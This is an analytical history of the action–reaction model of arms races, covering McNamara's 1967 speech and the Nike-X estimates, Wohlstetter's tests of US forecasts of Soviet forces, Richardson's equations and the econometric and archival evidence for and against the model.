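# The action–reaction model of arms races and its critics

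## What McNamara claimed in 1967 and how the cycle is supposed to work

According to the action–reaction model of arms races, a country builds up its weapons mainly because a rival has built up its own or seems about to. The rival then does the same, and both end up with more weapons and no more security. The idea is older than nuclear weapons, but its best-known statement is a speech that Robert McNamara, US defense secretary under Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, gave in San Francisco on 18 September 1967. Critics attacked the model within a few years. Political scientists and economists have since tested it against military budgets and archives, and writers on artificial intelligence now use it to describe the competition between the United States and China and between AI companies.

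McNamara's speech arose from a dispute over missile defence. Both superpowers had intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), land-based missiles able to reach the other's territory. The United States had 1,000 Minuteman ICBMs in underground silos, 656 missiles on submarines and about 600 long-range bombers. In the speech, published as *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech by Sec. of Defense Robert McNamara* (1967), he estimated that 400 of the weapons on alert could destroy over a third of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. American policy rested on what he called assured destruction, the ability to inflict unacceptable damage on an attacker even after absorbing its first strike. An anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system threatens that ability by shooting down incoming missiles.

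By 1966 the Soviet Union was building an ABM system around Moscow. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, wanted an American system, Nike-X, and Congress had provided about $168 million for its production that the administration had not requested, McNamara wrote late that year in *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*. He thought that defending American cities against Soviet missiles would be a waste of money, and he hoped that the Soviet government could come to see its own system the same way. At a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967, he explained to a "bemused" Premier Alexei Kosygin why missile defences were destabilising, according to the National Security Archive's *Strategic Stability During Middle Cold War* (2021). Kosygin replied that he saw nothing provocative in the Soviet system, Gwertzman reported in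 the Washington Star (*U.S. to Build Missile Defense But Still Wants Arms Controls*, 1967).

The San Francisco speech was an odd compromise. McNamara spent nearly three quarters of it on the US–Soviet balance and the futility of a new arms race, but he also used it to announce a "thin" $5 billion ABM system, meant to stop the few crude missiles that China might have by the mid-1970s. He admitted that there would be strong pressure to expand it into a system aimed at the Soviet Union, and Senator J. William Fulbright predicted that the pressure would succeed. Michael Krepon, a historian of arms control, calls the speech "deeply conflicted" in *Action, Reaction* (Arms Control Wonk, 2014).

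### The cycle, step by step

The model takes its name from a passage in which McNamara said that the two powers "mutually influence one another's strategic plans". Whatever either of them intends, he said, a build-up on one side will "necessarily trigger reactions on the other side". He added, "It is precisely this action-reaction phenomenon that fuels an arms race."

McNamara counted "realistically potential actions" as triggers too, so a country can set off the cycle just by looking as if it might build something. *NAC ABM Briefing MAR 1967* (1967), a briefing on missile defence, gives an example. Exaggerated Soviet claims had helped create the "missile gap", a supposed Soviet lead in missiles, and the main result was an American build-up that left the Soviet Union worse off.

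McNamara's memorandum on Nike-X is enough to trace one full turn of the cycle, with the United States as the side that reacts. The Soviet Union moved first, with the Moscow system and a second network of launchers, known as Tallinn, across the country's north-western approaches. American analysts then had to identify both systems. They were sure about Moscow but disagreed about Tallinn, which some took for a defence against bombers and others for a cheap ABM.

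Planners could not wait for proof of a Soviet programme before responding, because weapons take so long to build that the response would come years late. If Johnson had approved Nike-X in January 1967, the first parts would have come into service in fiscal year 1971 and the last in 1974 or 1975. But McNamara expected at most two years between the first sign that the Soviets were developing MIRVs (several warheads on one missile, each aimed at its own target) and the start of deployment.

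Planners therefore buy weapons to meet a threat worse than the one they expect. McNamara made this a rule in the speech, saying that security depends on "assuming a worst plausible case". The memorandum estimated that about 470 Minuteman missiles would survive a Soviet attack under the strongest threat that American intelligence projected for mid-1974, but only 90 would survive under a "greater-than-expected" threat, with six MIRVs on each of 200 large Soviet missiles.

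The next stage of the cycle is buying weapons. The United States went ahead with the Poseidon submarine missile and with Minuteman III, which carried three MIRVs each, as a hedge against Soviet MIRVs and a full-scale Soviet ABM system, though it had no firm evidence of either. McNamara projected that by mid-1976 American missiles would carry 6,931 warheads, against between 1,083 and 1,608 on the Soviet side. Soviet planners looking at those numbers would face the same problem American planners had just faced, and their response would begin the next turn of the cycle.

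McNamara thought the American half of the cycle had already gone too far. *Notes on Meeting with the President in Austin, Texas, December 6, 1966* (1966) records him telling Johnson and the Joint Chiefs, "We have over-reacted". General John McConnell of the Air Force argued instead that the Soviet Union had not wholly wasted its money on defences if they had forced the United States to spend heavily on getting through them.

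### Four claims in one

People who argue about the model are often arguing about different things, because it contains four claims:

- Reaction: what one side builds changes what the other side builds.
- Overestimation: planners regularly expect the rival to build more than it does, and arm against that inflated figure.
- Amplification: the responses feed on each other, so that both sides' forces or budgets keep growing.
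- Restraint: if one side holds back, the other will hold back too.

Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the rest. Reaction does not imply amplification, for instance, because a response can be smaller than the move that caused it. Suppose one country adds 100 missiles, its rival answers with 50, and each later answer is half the size of the one before. The additions run 100, 50, 25 and so on, and the two countries together never add more than 200. If every answer is instead a fifth larger than the last move, the additions run 100, 120, 144 and never stop. (The physicist Lewis Fry Richardson had put this condition into equations well before McNamara spoke.)

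Amplification requires some reaction, but not bad estimates. Two governments with perfect intelligence about each other would still race if each insisted on being ten per cent ahead. Two growing arsenals are not enough to prove amplification, since both can grow for domestic reasons. McNamara described one such reason in the same speech, a "mad momentum" in nuclear weaponry. If a weapon works well, people in many quarters press the government to buy far more of it than it needs. He put this explanation alongside action and reaction, but the two are different.

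A planner can overestimate the forces of a rival who is building to a fixed schedule and not reacting at all. In 1967 McNamara conceded an error of this kind. Miller and Arbatov quote him in *Mad Momentum Redux* as saying that the United States would not have needed so large a nuclear force if it had had more accurate information about Soviet plans.

But a large force can also come from a deliberate margin of safety rather than a wrong forecast. In a partial transcript that Arms Control Wonk reproduces, McNamara advised Kennedy on 5 December 1962 to take the estimated requirement for strategic forces and "double it and buy it". He wanted twice what any reasonable person would call necessary because he did not think the country could risk having too small a force. He would have added this margin even to an accurate estimate, but a Soviet observer counting silos could not have distinguished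 it from the result of a wrong forecast.

American intelligence could also underestimate Soviet forces. By McNamara's account, analysts had expected a year before the memorandum that the Soviet Union would have 200 to 250 of its smaller new ICBMs, the SS-11, by mid-1968. By the time of the memorandum, they expected 320 to 400. The Soviet build-up had exceeded the official estimate but stayed within the "higher than expected" case that the Pentagon used to plan its purchases, so whether the United States had overestimated it depends on whether one uses the official estimate or the higher case.

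The most important claim for policy is that restraint by one side leads to restraint by the other. This does not follow from the claim that each side responds to the other's buildup. A government may match every increase by its rival yet treat every pause as a chance to get ahead. Both sides may also hold back at the same time because one has run out of money, not because it is following the other's example.

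### The Nike-X calculation

McNamara's case against defending American cities rested on reaction and amplification, and he quantified the first in the memorandum. He compared two versions of Nike-X, both of which would have covered the whole country with long-range interceptors. Posture A added short-range interceptors around 25 cities, and Posture B placed them more densely around 50. The table gives his estimates of American deaths in an all-out war in 1976.

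| US programme | Cost to build | Soviets strike first: deaths if no Soviet reaction | Soviets strike first: deaths after Soviet reaction | US strikes first: deaths if no Soviet reaction | US strikes first: deaths after Soviet reaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No Nike-X | – | 100 million | – | 80 million | – |
| Posture A | $9.9 billion | 15 million | 90 million | 15 million | 75 million |
| Posture B | $19.4 billion | 10 million | 75 million | 5 million | 70 million |

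Without a Soviet response, the defence looks like good value for its cost. McNamara modelled a Soviet response of 200 mobile ICBMs against Posture A or 650 against Posture B, which would undo most of the benefit.

The columns where the United States strikes first show why McNamara expected the Soviets to respond. He believed that Soviet leaders, like American ones, wanted above all to deter an attack, and so needed to be sure of doing terrible damage in retaliation. An American shield that cut the toll of that retaliation from 80 million to 15 million or 5 million would take away their deterrent. They would have "no alternative", he wrote, but to restore it. In Austin he extended the argument to amplification. The United States, he said, could not then stop at its first $10 billion system and would have to enlarge both its defences and its offensive forces. The two countries would go through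 two decades of escalation, spending $30 to $40 billion each, and neither would be better off at the end.

In McNamara's account, whether the Soviet Union could afford to offset an American defence depended on how many American deaths Soviet leaders thought were enough to deter. For each dollar the United States spent on defence, the Soviet Union would have to spend $0.25 if 22 million deaths were enough, $0.50 at 33 million, $1 at 44 million, $1.25 at 55 million and about $1.67 at 66 million. The response in the table brings the toll of Soviet retaliation back to 70 or 75 million, above that range. On McNamara's own figures, the full offset would therefore apparently have cost the Soviet Union more than the shield cost the United States. He could reply that the American cost estimates were probably too low by half or more, and he expected an anti-Soviet system, once begun, to reach $40 billion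 in ten years.

The offset was also incomplete. With Posture B in place and the Soviet missiles added, a Soviet first strike would kill 25 million fewer Americans than it would with no defence. McNamara did not consider this reduction meaningful, though someone who took the figures at face value might well have disagreed. According to a footnote, the figures were highly sensitive to small changes in the forces and the pattern of attack.

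The largest uncertainty is whether the Soviet Union would have reacted to an American ABM system, as McNamara assumed. Nobody had observed such a reaction, because no American system existed. McNamara called the absence of a response "a most unrealistic assumption" in the memorandum and "inconceivable" in Austin, where he also cited an Air Force study and an intelligence estimate that the Soviet Union would have to respond. General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, was not persuaded. He said that nobody could confidently predict the Soviet response, that responding would divert Soviet resources from other things, and that a shield might save 30 to 50 million lives. Neither man could settle the matter with evidence, since the only reaction on record was the American one to Soviet defences.

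### From explanation to policy

McNamara proposed a treaty as the remedy. In the memorandum he asked Johnson to authorise talks on limiting ABMs, and in San Francisco he called for an agreement "first to limit and later to reduce" both countries' offensive and defensive nuclear forces. A treaty with safeguards does not depend on the restraint claim, because neither side has to trust the other to follow its example. Miller and Arbatov credit the speech with prompting the strategic arms negotiations that began two years later.

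George Rathjens of MIT, who had served on defence science panels, took the model further in *Scientific American* in 1969. He argued that the way to break the "action-reaction chains" was to reduce each side's uncertainty about the other's intentions and capabilities. This remedy addresses worst-case planning, so it works only to the extent that such planning drives the race.

Some officials wanted to buy new weapons so that they could trade them away in arms talks. Paul Warnke, later President Carter's chief arms negotiator, replied that the Soviet Union would only build something comparable, and that negotiations meant to produce "reciprocal restraint" would end up feeding the arms race. "Apes on a Treadmill", his best-known version of this argument, appeared in *Foreign Policy* in 1975. It was a rebuttal to the strategist Albert Wohlstetter, who a year earlier had dismissed the action–reaction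 idea as a "portentous tautology".

Not all supporters of arms control believed that the Soviet Union would slow down if the United States did. Harold Brown, Carter's Secretary of Defense, agreed that the Soviets built up when the United States did, but he said that "when we slow down, the Soviets build up" as well, in a remark quoted by Arms Control Wonk.

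## Wohlstetter's test: did the United States overestimate Soviet forces, and was it racing?

Albert Wohlstetter joined the debate about the arms race through the argument over missile defence. In the 1950s he had led RAND Corporation studies on protecting American bombers and missiles from surprise attack. In 1969, as a professor at the University of Chicago, he testified to the Senate in favour of Safeguard, an ABM system meant mainly to protect American retaliatory forces. Opponents said it would start a new round of the arms race. Wohlstetter replied that American spending on nuclear forces had not been spiralling, and he made the full case in "Is There a Strategic Arms Race?" (*Foreign Policy*, 1974). "Racing Forward? Or Ambling Back?" (1976) restates the case and answers his critics. Zarate and Sokolski reprint it in *Nuclear Heuristics* (2009).

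Wohlstetter accepted that rivals affect each other, writing in 1974 that "some connection is only to be expected" between one side's forces and the other's. He objected to the stronger doctrine that exaggerated estimates of the enemy drove the competition, causing budgets and arsenals to grow without limit and making war more likely. He joked that its supporters had rewritten Newton's third law as "For Every Action There Is An Opposing Greater-Than-Equal Reaction". His data bear on the claims about exaggerated estimates and unlimited growth, and deal almost entirely with American estimates, budgets and arsenals.

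### The forecasts

To test whether the United States habitually overestimated Soviet forces, Wohlstetter needed forecasts precise enough to check. He took them from the Secretary of Defense's annual budget statements to Congress from 1962 to 1972. Each forecast gave a low and a high figure for the missiles or bombers the Soviet Union would have by a stated date, and American intelligence could later count the actual number. The forecasts also mattered for policy, because the Secretary used them to justify what he wanted to buy.

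Wohlstetter found 51 long-range forecasts he could check by mid-1972. The midpoint of the range exceeded the actual Soviet total in only two of them. The high end reached the total in nine, and the low end never exceeded it. For submarine missiles, the midpoints came to about three-quarters of the eventual number. For bombers, the Secretaries kept predicting cuts far larger than those the Soviet Union made.

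The ICBM forecasts were too low by an average of about 80 silos for each year they covered, and the annual shortfall grew by roughly 13 silos from one year's forecasts to the next. In January 1964 McNamara warned Congress that past estimates had "consistently overestimated" Soviet ICBM strength and asked it to bear this in mind when reading the new figures for 1967. The midpoint of those figures was 120 silos too low, and the forecast for 1967 that he gave a year later missed by even more.

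Wohlstetter also checked whether the Secretaries' forecasts differed from those of the Air Force, which had a reputation for alarmism. In the autumns of 1961 and 1962, Air Force forecasts exceeded both the official consensus and the eventual Soviet force. From 1963, however, even the Air Force's high figures for the most distant years were below what the Soviet Union built. By the autumn of 1967, the Air Force had accepted the consensus.

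This is strong evidence about the 1960s, but it is narrower than 51 forecasts would suggest. The forecasts overlap, and they come from a few Secretaries who relied on much the same intelligence about a single Soviet build-up. One mistaken belief about Soviet plans could account for most of the errors.

### The missile gap

The starting date matters too, because the most famous overestimates came before 1962. According to Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, American intelligence in the mid-1950s projected 700 to 800 Soviet heavy bombers, but the Soviet Union never fielded more than 150, plus 50 used as tankers. The "missile gap" followed. After the first Soviet ICBM test and the launch of Sputnik in 1957, an official estimate allowed for up to 500 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1961, but there turned out to be four. Satellite photographs taken that year showed that the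 Soviet leaders had decided to wait for a better missile before deploying in numbers.

Garthoff attributes these errors to poor information and a deliberate bias towards the worst case. Estimators reasoned that underestimating Soviet forces could bring disaster, while overestimating them would only mean buying more protection than necessary. His explanation is very close to the overestimation claim.

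Wohlstetter answered that the gap was only in ICBMs, and that over the same period the United States had greatly underestimated the number of shorter-range Soviet missiles that could reach Europe. For 1963 the two errors roughly cancelled out. He also noted that Soviet exaggeration had contributed to the ICBM overestimate, so American habits were not the only cause.

The first answer is good evidence against a general bias in counting Soviet missiles, but it is a weaker answer to the action–reaction model, because missiles aimed at Europe and missiles aimed at the United States affected American purchases differently. The United States made large overestimates up to 1961 and then underestimated for a decade. The build-up that followed the missile gap was a response to ICBMs that did not exist. McNamara conceded in 1967 that it had gone too far, and the later underestimates did not reverse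 it.

### Why the forecasts were too low

Wohlstetter thought the missile gap explained part of the change, because it had embarrassed the intelligence agencies and they overcorrected. Overestimating had become more disreputable than simply being wrong. McNamara's warnings against exaggeration also helped him resist the armed services' requests for more weapons.

A second explanation is that many officials and outside experts believed the Soviet Union would settle for a "minimum deterrent" of a couple of hundred missiles aimed at cities, about the number it had in 1964 and 1965. When construction of one type of missile paused, they took this as a sign that the programme was levelling off. Wohlstetter suggested that bad winters or the changeover to a new model might have caused the pauses.

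According to *Soviet Strategic Force Development, 1960-72*, an internal CIA history, analysts generally leaned toward the view that the Soviets were seeking supremacy in strategic forces, but the board responsible for the national estimates did not believe the Soviets could realistically hope for a decisive lead. A low forecast could therefore come from the belief that Soviet leaders would see that a larger aim was out of reach, as well as from the belief that their aims were modest.

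The Wilson Center reports that the intelligence community and the Johnson administration began to see the estimates as a problem in the mid-1960s, partly because the Soviet arsenal was growing unexpectedly. Wohlstetter admitted that his explanations for the errors were speculative, and he found it hard to see why the errors lasted so long after the evidence contradicted the estimates.

### The replies

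Morton Halperin and Jeremy Stone, two supporters of arms control, replied in *Foreign Policy* in 1974 that Wohlstetter was attacking a "straw man". They said analysts were unlikely to believe that anything was invariable. Wohlstetter answered with a page of quotations. In the first, from 1969, Stone himself had written that the Defense Department "invariably exaggerates the Soviet threat". Wohlstetter added that his figures also refuted the more moderate claim that planners only tend to exaggerate.

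Wohlstetter clearly refuted the extreme version. The moderate version is harder to refute, because some of the people he quoted were talking about worst-case planning, not forecasts. McNamara, for one, was describing his rule for buying weapons. A government that plans for the worst case can buy too many weapons even when its forecast is too low.

Wohlstetter's sample also leaves out missile defence. The United States developed MIRVs partly to get through a Soviet ABM system. Between 1966 and 1969 American analysts sharply cut their forecasts of that system, and the ABM Treaty of 1972 then limited each country to two sites. In this case the United States did arm against an inflated forecast, while it was underestimating the number of Soviet silos.

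In his 1975 article "The Delicate Balance of Error", Michael Nacht accepted that the forecasts had been low but said they had improved. According to Wohlstetter, Nacht compared the total number of missiles predicted for a given date with the actual Soviet total. Wohlstetter illustrated the flaw in this method with an imaginary forecaster who predicts every year that the enemy will add 10 launchers, while the enemy adds 100.

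| Year | Predicted total | Actual total | Ratio | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 100 | 0.10 | 90 |
| 2 | 110 | 200 | 0.55 | 90 |
| 10 | 910 | 1,000 | 0.91 | 90 |

The forecaster has learned nothing by the tenth year, yet looks 91 per cent accurate because nearly all of the predicted total consists of launchers that already exist and that anyone can count. It is more useful to compare predicted with actual additions, and the real forecasts did badly on that measure. After Wohlstetter allowed for silos already under construction at the time of each forecast, the typical forecast predicted only about a third of the silos that the Soviet Union went on to add.

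The argument succeeds against Nacht, since someone deciding what to buy needs to know how the other side's force will change. Wohlstetter's claim that the forecasts kept getting worse is weaker. It holds for 1962 to 1969 as a whole, but he reports in a footnote to his 1976 essay that there was no statistically significant trend in either direction from 1965 on. This suggests that the forecasts got worse early and then stayed bad.

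### Was the United States racing?

Wohlstetter thought a country could hardly be racing unless it was at least rapidly increasing its forces or its spending. He therefore collected several measures of American strategic forces, meaning long-range nuclear forces and defences against their Soviet counterparts.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Strategic budget, in 1976 dollars | Fell from $32.6 billion (fiscal 1952) to $7.7 billion (fiscal 1976) |
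| Total explosive yield | Fell by 1972 to two-fifths of its peak, about the 1955 level |
| Equivalent megatonnage | Fell by nearly half from its peak around 1960 |
| All warheads, offensive and defensive | Peaked in 1964 about 30 per cent above the 1972 level |
| Offensive warheads only | Rose by about half between 1958–60 and 1972 |

Strategic spending fell even when the comparison starts after the Korean War, since the budget at the end of the 1950s was still more than three times that of 1976. The size of the decline depends on what counts as strategic spending. The Brookings Institution, a Washington research organisation, included a share of general overheads such as intelligence and communications, and by its method the 1962 budget was nearly double that of 1976. Wohlstetter thought these additions arbitrary, but he knew of no method that showed an increase.

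He explained that few people had noticed because public debate focused on new weapons and left out the old ones being retired. In 1956 the strategic force had included nearly 1,500 B-47 medium bombers and some 850 tanker aircraft, all of which later left service. The number of air defence aircraft and missiles fell from over 8,000 in 1959 to less than a seventh of that in 1972.

When Paul Warnke suggested that two countries running at different speeds might still be racing, Wohlstetter replied that the United States and the Soviet Union were moving in opposite directions. He was right that American strategic budgets did not escalate between the early 1960s and 1976.

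The measures of military power are more open to dispute, and the answer depends largely on which one is used. Equivalent megatonnage takes into account that a large bomb wastes much of its energy on the area nearest to it. The area a weapon can destroy is proportional to its yield to the power of two-thirds, so an 8-megaton bomb destroys about four times the area of a 1-megaton bomb. Between 1958–60 and 1972, the number of American offensive warheads rose by half, while their average yield fell by more than three-quarters. If every warhead is assumed to have had the average yield, equivalent megatonnage fell to about 55 per cent of its earlier level, close to what Wohlstetter found.

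This is a sensible way to measure damage to cities but a poor way to measure the threat to missiles in hardened silos. Against a silo, accuracy matters more than yield. A standard index divides the same yield term by the square of the typical miss distance:

silo-killing power = number of warheads × yield^(2/3) ÷ (miss distance)²

Halving the miss distance therefore has the same effect as making every warhead eight times as powerful. If American miss distances had halved while equivalent megatonnage fell to 55 per cent of its earlier level, the force's power against silos would have more than doubled. MIRVs add to the problem, because a count of missiles stays the same when each one carries three warheads instead of one.

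Wohlstetter knew this. He had argued in 1967 that MIRVs and better accuracy would make a missile force far more efficient at destroying the other side's missiles on the ground, which was one of his reasons for supporting missile defence. In 1976 he answered that new technology had, on balance, made American forces safer. Missiles in silos and submarines were harder to destroy than the bombers of the 1950s, which had sat on a few exposed bases, and they were cheaper and easier to control. Accurate weapons could also destroy their targets with smaller explosions and fewer civilian deaths.

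These are good arguments against the view that every innovation makes everyone less secure, but the two countries could still have been competing in accuracy and warheads. Wohlstetter himself cited the political scientist Samuel Huntington's point that a government can improve the quality of its weapons instead of spending more. If Huntington was right, a country can compete fiercely while its budget falls.

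### Estimates after 1976

By the time Wohlstetter restated his case, the main question for American intelligence was no longer how many missiles the Soviet Union would have. In *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, Podvig (2008) used Soviet archival documents to check American estimates of Soviet missiles, and found that the United States knew the numbers well but seriously overestimated what the missiles could do.

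In the mid-1970s American intelligence estimated that the first Soviet MIRVed missiles typically missed their targets by about 470 metres. In 1976 the government asked a panel of outside experts, known as Team B, to reassess the evidence, and the panel judged Soviet missiles to be more accurate. Later official estimates lowered the figure to about 400 metres. According to the Soviet documents it was 650 to 700 metres, so even the original estimate had overstated the missiles' accuracy.

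The same thing happened with the improved missiles that the Soviet Union began testing in 1977. American analysts estimated their miss distance at 220 to 280 metres, while Soviet planners put it at 350 to 400. Because power against silos depends on the square of the miss distance, assuming 250 metres instead of 375 makes each warhead look more than twice as effective.

The consequences for American planning were large. A 1978 estimate projected that by 1988 no more than about 17 of the 1,000 American ICBM silos would survive an attack with two warheads aimed at each. In 1981 American intelligence reported that such an attack could already destroy 75 to 80 per cent of them. By Podvig's calculation, the Soviet force barely reached that capability in 1991. Some projections of Soviet ICBM warheads were also far too high. One went as high as 14,000 by the mid-1980s, more than twice the total from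 Podvig's figures for 1985.

These estimates fed the fear of a "window of vulnerability", a period in the 1980s when the Soviet Union might be able to destroy most American ICBMs and exploit the advantage politically. The fear helped lead to the MX missile, the Trident II submarine missile and the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's missile defence programme. The claim that the United States overestimated Soviet forces therefore fits its estimates of missile accuracy in the 1970s rather well, although it fits its estimates of Soviet launchers in the 1960s badly.

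Wohlstetter's work contributed to the change of mood, and his study formed part of the background to Team B, although he declined an invitation to join it. In 1976 he warned that it would be unfortunate to "swing from understatement to the opposite extreme".

### Low forecasts and Soviet reactions

Wohlstetter's forecasts undermine the idea that overestimates of Soviet missiles drove the cycle. If American planners underestimated how many missiles the Soviet Union would deploy in the later 1960s, fear of missiles that did not exist cannot explain what they bought to counter them. His budget figures also count against a simple American reaction, since American strategic spending fell while the Soviet Union went from 209 operational ICBM launchers in 1965 to about 1,450 in 1971.

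Neither finding shows why the Soviet Union was building. It would have built more than the Americans forecast whether it was determined to catch up with the 1,000 Minuteman missiles or following a plan of its own. Garthoff observes that American estimators almost never considered that Soviet programmes might be partly a response to American ones. If they were, this omission could have made the forecasts too low. Wohlstetter blamed the opposite mistake. He thought action–reaction thinking made the forecasts worse, because officials reasoned that the Soviets would not try to catch up, knowing that the United States would respond.

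Later writers have sometimes drawn more from Wohlstetter's work than it can support. Trachtenberg (2020), in *Is There A (New) Strategic Arms Race?*, credits Wohlstetter and the strategist Colin Gray with refuting the "simplistic action-reaction paradigm". But Gray's position was more qualified. He agreed with Wohlstetter that the term "arms race" was as misleading as it was informative, and he rejected the idea that the Soviet Union matched each American weapon with one of its own. Yet Gray (1982), in *Understanding the Arms Race*, held that Soviet military effort responded to the overall level of American effort, and that large changes in American defence budgets would eventually lead to changes in Soviet ones.

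## Does one side's build-up cause the other's? Richardson's equations and the evidence

Gray's view that Soviet military effort followed the overall level of American effort is a claim about cause and effect, and American data alone cannot test it. Between the two world wars the British physicist Lewis Fry Richardson had found a way to state such claims precisely. He wrote one equation for each country:

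dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The letters x and y stand for the two countries' levels of arms, and the left-hand sides for how fast those levels are changing. In the first equation, the term ky means that the first country arms faster the more arms its rival has, and the reaction coefficient k sets the strength of that response. The term −ax represents cost and fatigue, which slow the build-up more as the country's own arsenal grows. The constant g covers every motive that does not depend on the rival's arms, from territorial ambition to lobbying by an arms industry. The second equation has the same three parts, with l as the reaction coefficient, b as the coefficient for cost and fatigue, and h as the second country's own motives.

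If kl is less than ab, each arsenal settles at a fixed level. If kl is greater than ab, the reactions are stronger than the drag, and the arsenals grow without limit as long as both countries have some motive of their own to arm.

The table shows where the two countries settle when a and b are 1, k is 0.5 and h is 10.

| Second country's reaction (l) | First country's own motive (g) | First country settles at | Second country settles at |
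|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 12 | 16 |
| 0 | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| 0 | 4 | 9 | 10 |

When both countries react, a fall in the first country's own motive eventually leads it to cut 8 units and the second to cut 4. At the start, the first country cuts at a rate of 6 units a year while the second cuts nothing, because the arsenal it responds to has not yet shrunk. Someone who checked too early would conclude that restraint had failed. Restraint does fail when l is zero, because the second country then stays at 10 units whatever the first does.

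In Richardson's model, if one side's build-up drives the other's, then one side's restraint will also encourage restraint in the other. This follows only because Richardson assumed that a government responds to cuts exactly as strongly as it responds to increases. His equations would not describe a government that matched every increase but ignored every cut.

Restraint can matter far more in the unstable case. Suppose k and l rise to 1.2 and g and h are −10, meaning that the countries are friendly enough to disarm if neither had weapons to fear. Both arsenals eventually grow without limit if they total more than 100, and shrink to nothing if they total less. Two countries with 60 units each would be racing, but if one suddenly cut to 30, both would end up disarming. Whether any real rivalry works like this depends on the coefficients, which have to be measured.

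### The statistical tests

Richardson himself tried to estimate the coefficients in his equations, using the arms race before the First World War. Rattinger (1976), in *Econometrics and Arms Races*, judged his methods crude and blamed them for several doubtful or mistaken conclusions. Better tests began around 1971, when researchers adopted economists' methods for analysing series of yearly figures.

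Majeski and Jones (1981), in *Arms Race Modeling*, examined twelve pairs of spending series commonly described as arms races. They essentially tested whether adding one country's past spending improved a forecast of the other's spending based on the other's own past spending. In most pairs, they found that the two countries' spending was independent. Where they did find a connection, Richardson's equations still did not fit.

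Richardson's model did no better with the superpowers. In *Military Spending in the United States, Soviet Union, and the People's Republic of China*, Cusack and Ward (1981) compared a modified version of the model with the explanation that governments use military spending partly to manage their own economies and politics. The Richardson model accounted poorly for all three countries' military budgets from 1949 to 1978. The results gave considerable support to the domestic explanation for the United States and the Soviet Union.

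Greece and Turkey look like a more promising case, since they are neighbours with long-running disputes. Dunne, Nikolaidou and Smith (2005), in *Is there an Arms Race between Greece and Turkey?*, tested whether the two countries' military budgets were cointegrated, meaning that they may drift but keep returning to a stable relationship. They found some cointegration, but not of the kind Richardson's model predicts.

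All three studies tested total military spending, which may be the wrong measure. Koubi (1999), in *Military Technology Races*, argued that rivalry between states, especially superpowers, often takes the form of a race for better technology. In the early 1980s the two superpowers accounted for about half of the world's military spending but about 80 per cent of its military research. Between 1981 and 1987 the American defence budget grew by 38 per cent while military research doubled, so a test of total spending would have missed much of the growth in research.

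### Why a null result is weak evidence

These tests failed to find Richardson's pattern, but they could easily have failed even if each side was reacting to the other. One reason is that the Soviet government kept its real military spending secret, so researchers had to rely on outside estimates. Cusack and Ward tried figures from two research institutes and from the defence analyst William T. Lee, and the choice significantly affected their results, especially for the Soviet Union.

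The series are also short. Rattinger described researchers as applying "almost ridiculously oversimplified models to short series of unreliable data". He calculated that a model with four explanatory variables and six yearly observations must account for more than 99 per cent of the variation before its fit is statistically significant. Neither a non-significant result nor an impressive-looking fit therefore proves much. He also discussed a suspicion that the standard methods make explosive races look stable. Proofs for long series contradict this, but he thought it might hold for the short series that arms researchers have.

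Another bias affects even long series. If the unexplained part of a budget tends to carry over from one year to the next, the usual method overstates how closely each year's budget follows the previous year's, which would make bureaucratic momentum look stronger than it is. By the formula Rattinger gives, a true dependence of 0.5 with a carry-over of 0.5 would be estimated as 0.8.

Even with better data, tests could miss some reactions. In the first row of the table above, each country is reacting to the other but both arsenals are constant, so a test that looks for changes in one following changes in the other cannot detect the reaction. A government can also respond by moving money from one weapon to another, which leaves the yearly total unchanged. The United States responded to Soviet missile defence by putting more warheads on its missiles while its strategic budget was falling.

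Timing also complicates these tests. A weapon may take a decade to develop, and a test that allows for a delay of only a year or two will miss the response. If planners act on what they expect the rival to build, as McNamara said they must, the response can even appear in the data before the action that prompted it. A test can also find a response where there is none, since two countries may arm at the same time because the same crisis alarmed both.

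The tests therefore count against a narrow version of the model, in which budgets follow each other promptly and in fixed proportion. They leave open whether particular weapons on one side led to particular decisions on the other. Answering that question requires knowing what the decision-makers were thinking.

### The Pentagon history and the Soviet interviews

In 1974 James Schlesinger, the US defense secretary, commissioned a classified history of the US-Soviet strategic arms competition since 1945. Ernest May, John Steinbruner and Thomas Wolfe completed it in 1981. They concluded that neither country had developed its forces "only in direct immediate reaction" to the other, and found "complex patterns of mutual influence". Trachtenberg, Dodge and Payne quote the passage in *The "Action-Reaction" Arms Race Narrative vs. Historical Realities* (2021), a National Institute for Public Policy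 study that defends American nuclear programmes against the charge that they start arms races.

Costlow, Peters and Balzer (2023) also use the history against the model in *A Misleading Metaphor*. They say the history found that responses were selective and slow, and depended on each country's strategic culture, budget and technology. They also cite a classified study that Fritz Ermarth and Thomas Wolfe completed for RAND in 1973, which found the responses so varied that no general theory covered them.

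This is good evidence against a mechanical cycle, but it only partly supports the critics. The passage from the Pentagon history rejects sweeping claims about "inexorable Soviet designs" in the same sentence as sweeping claims about action and reaction. "Mutual influence" is also close to what McNamara said in 1967, before adding that reactions were inevitable.

The history relied mainly on American records. The best source for the Soviet side is a set of interviews with more than twenty former Soviet officers, officials and analysts, which John Hines, a former US Army officer and government analyst, began in Moscow in 1990. The Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment sponsored a study based on the interviews, and Hines also used them in his doctoral thesis. In *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985*, Hines (1995) concluded that Soviet nuclear force building was "relatively unresponsive to U.S.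 actions".

He distinguished the quality of Soviet weapons from their quantity. Soviet technology was mostly reactive and often imitative. The Soviet Union rushed to develop MIRVs after the United States did, and it built the Buran space shuttle, over the Defence Ministry's objections, in the mistaken belief that the American shuttle was a military system. The number of weapons, however, depended mainly on the defence industry's need for steady production.

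The industry had this power because of how the Soviet government worked under Leonid Brezhnev, who replaced Nikita Khrushchev in 1964. Khrushchev had often cancelled weapons early in development. Brezhnev came from the defence industry and avoided decisions that would upset any powerful group. From 1965 a growing set of industrial ministries controlled much of the technical expertise, and at one point the country had 12 ICBM programmes in development. When some officials called for fewer missiles, industry representatives objected that cuts would cause unemployment, according to *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009).

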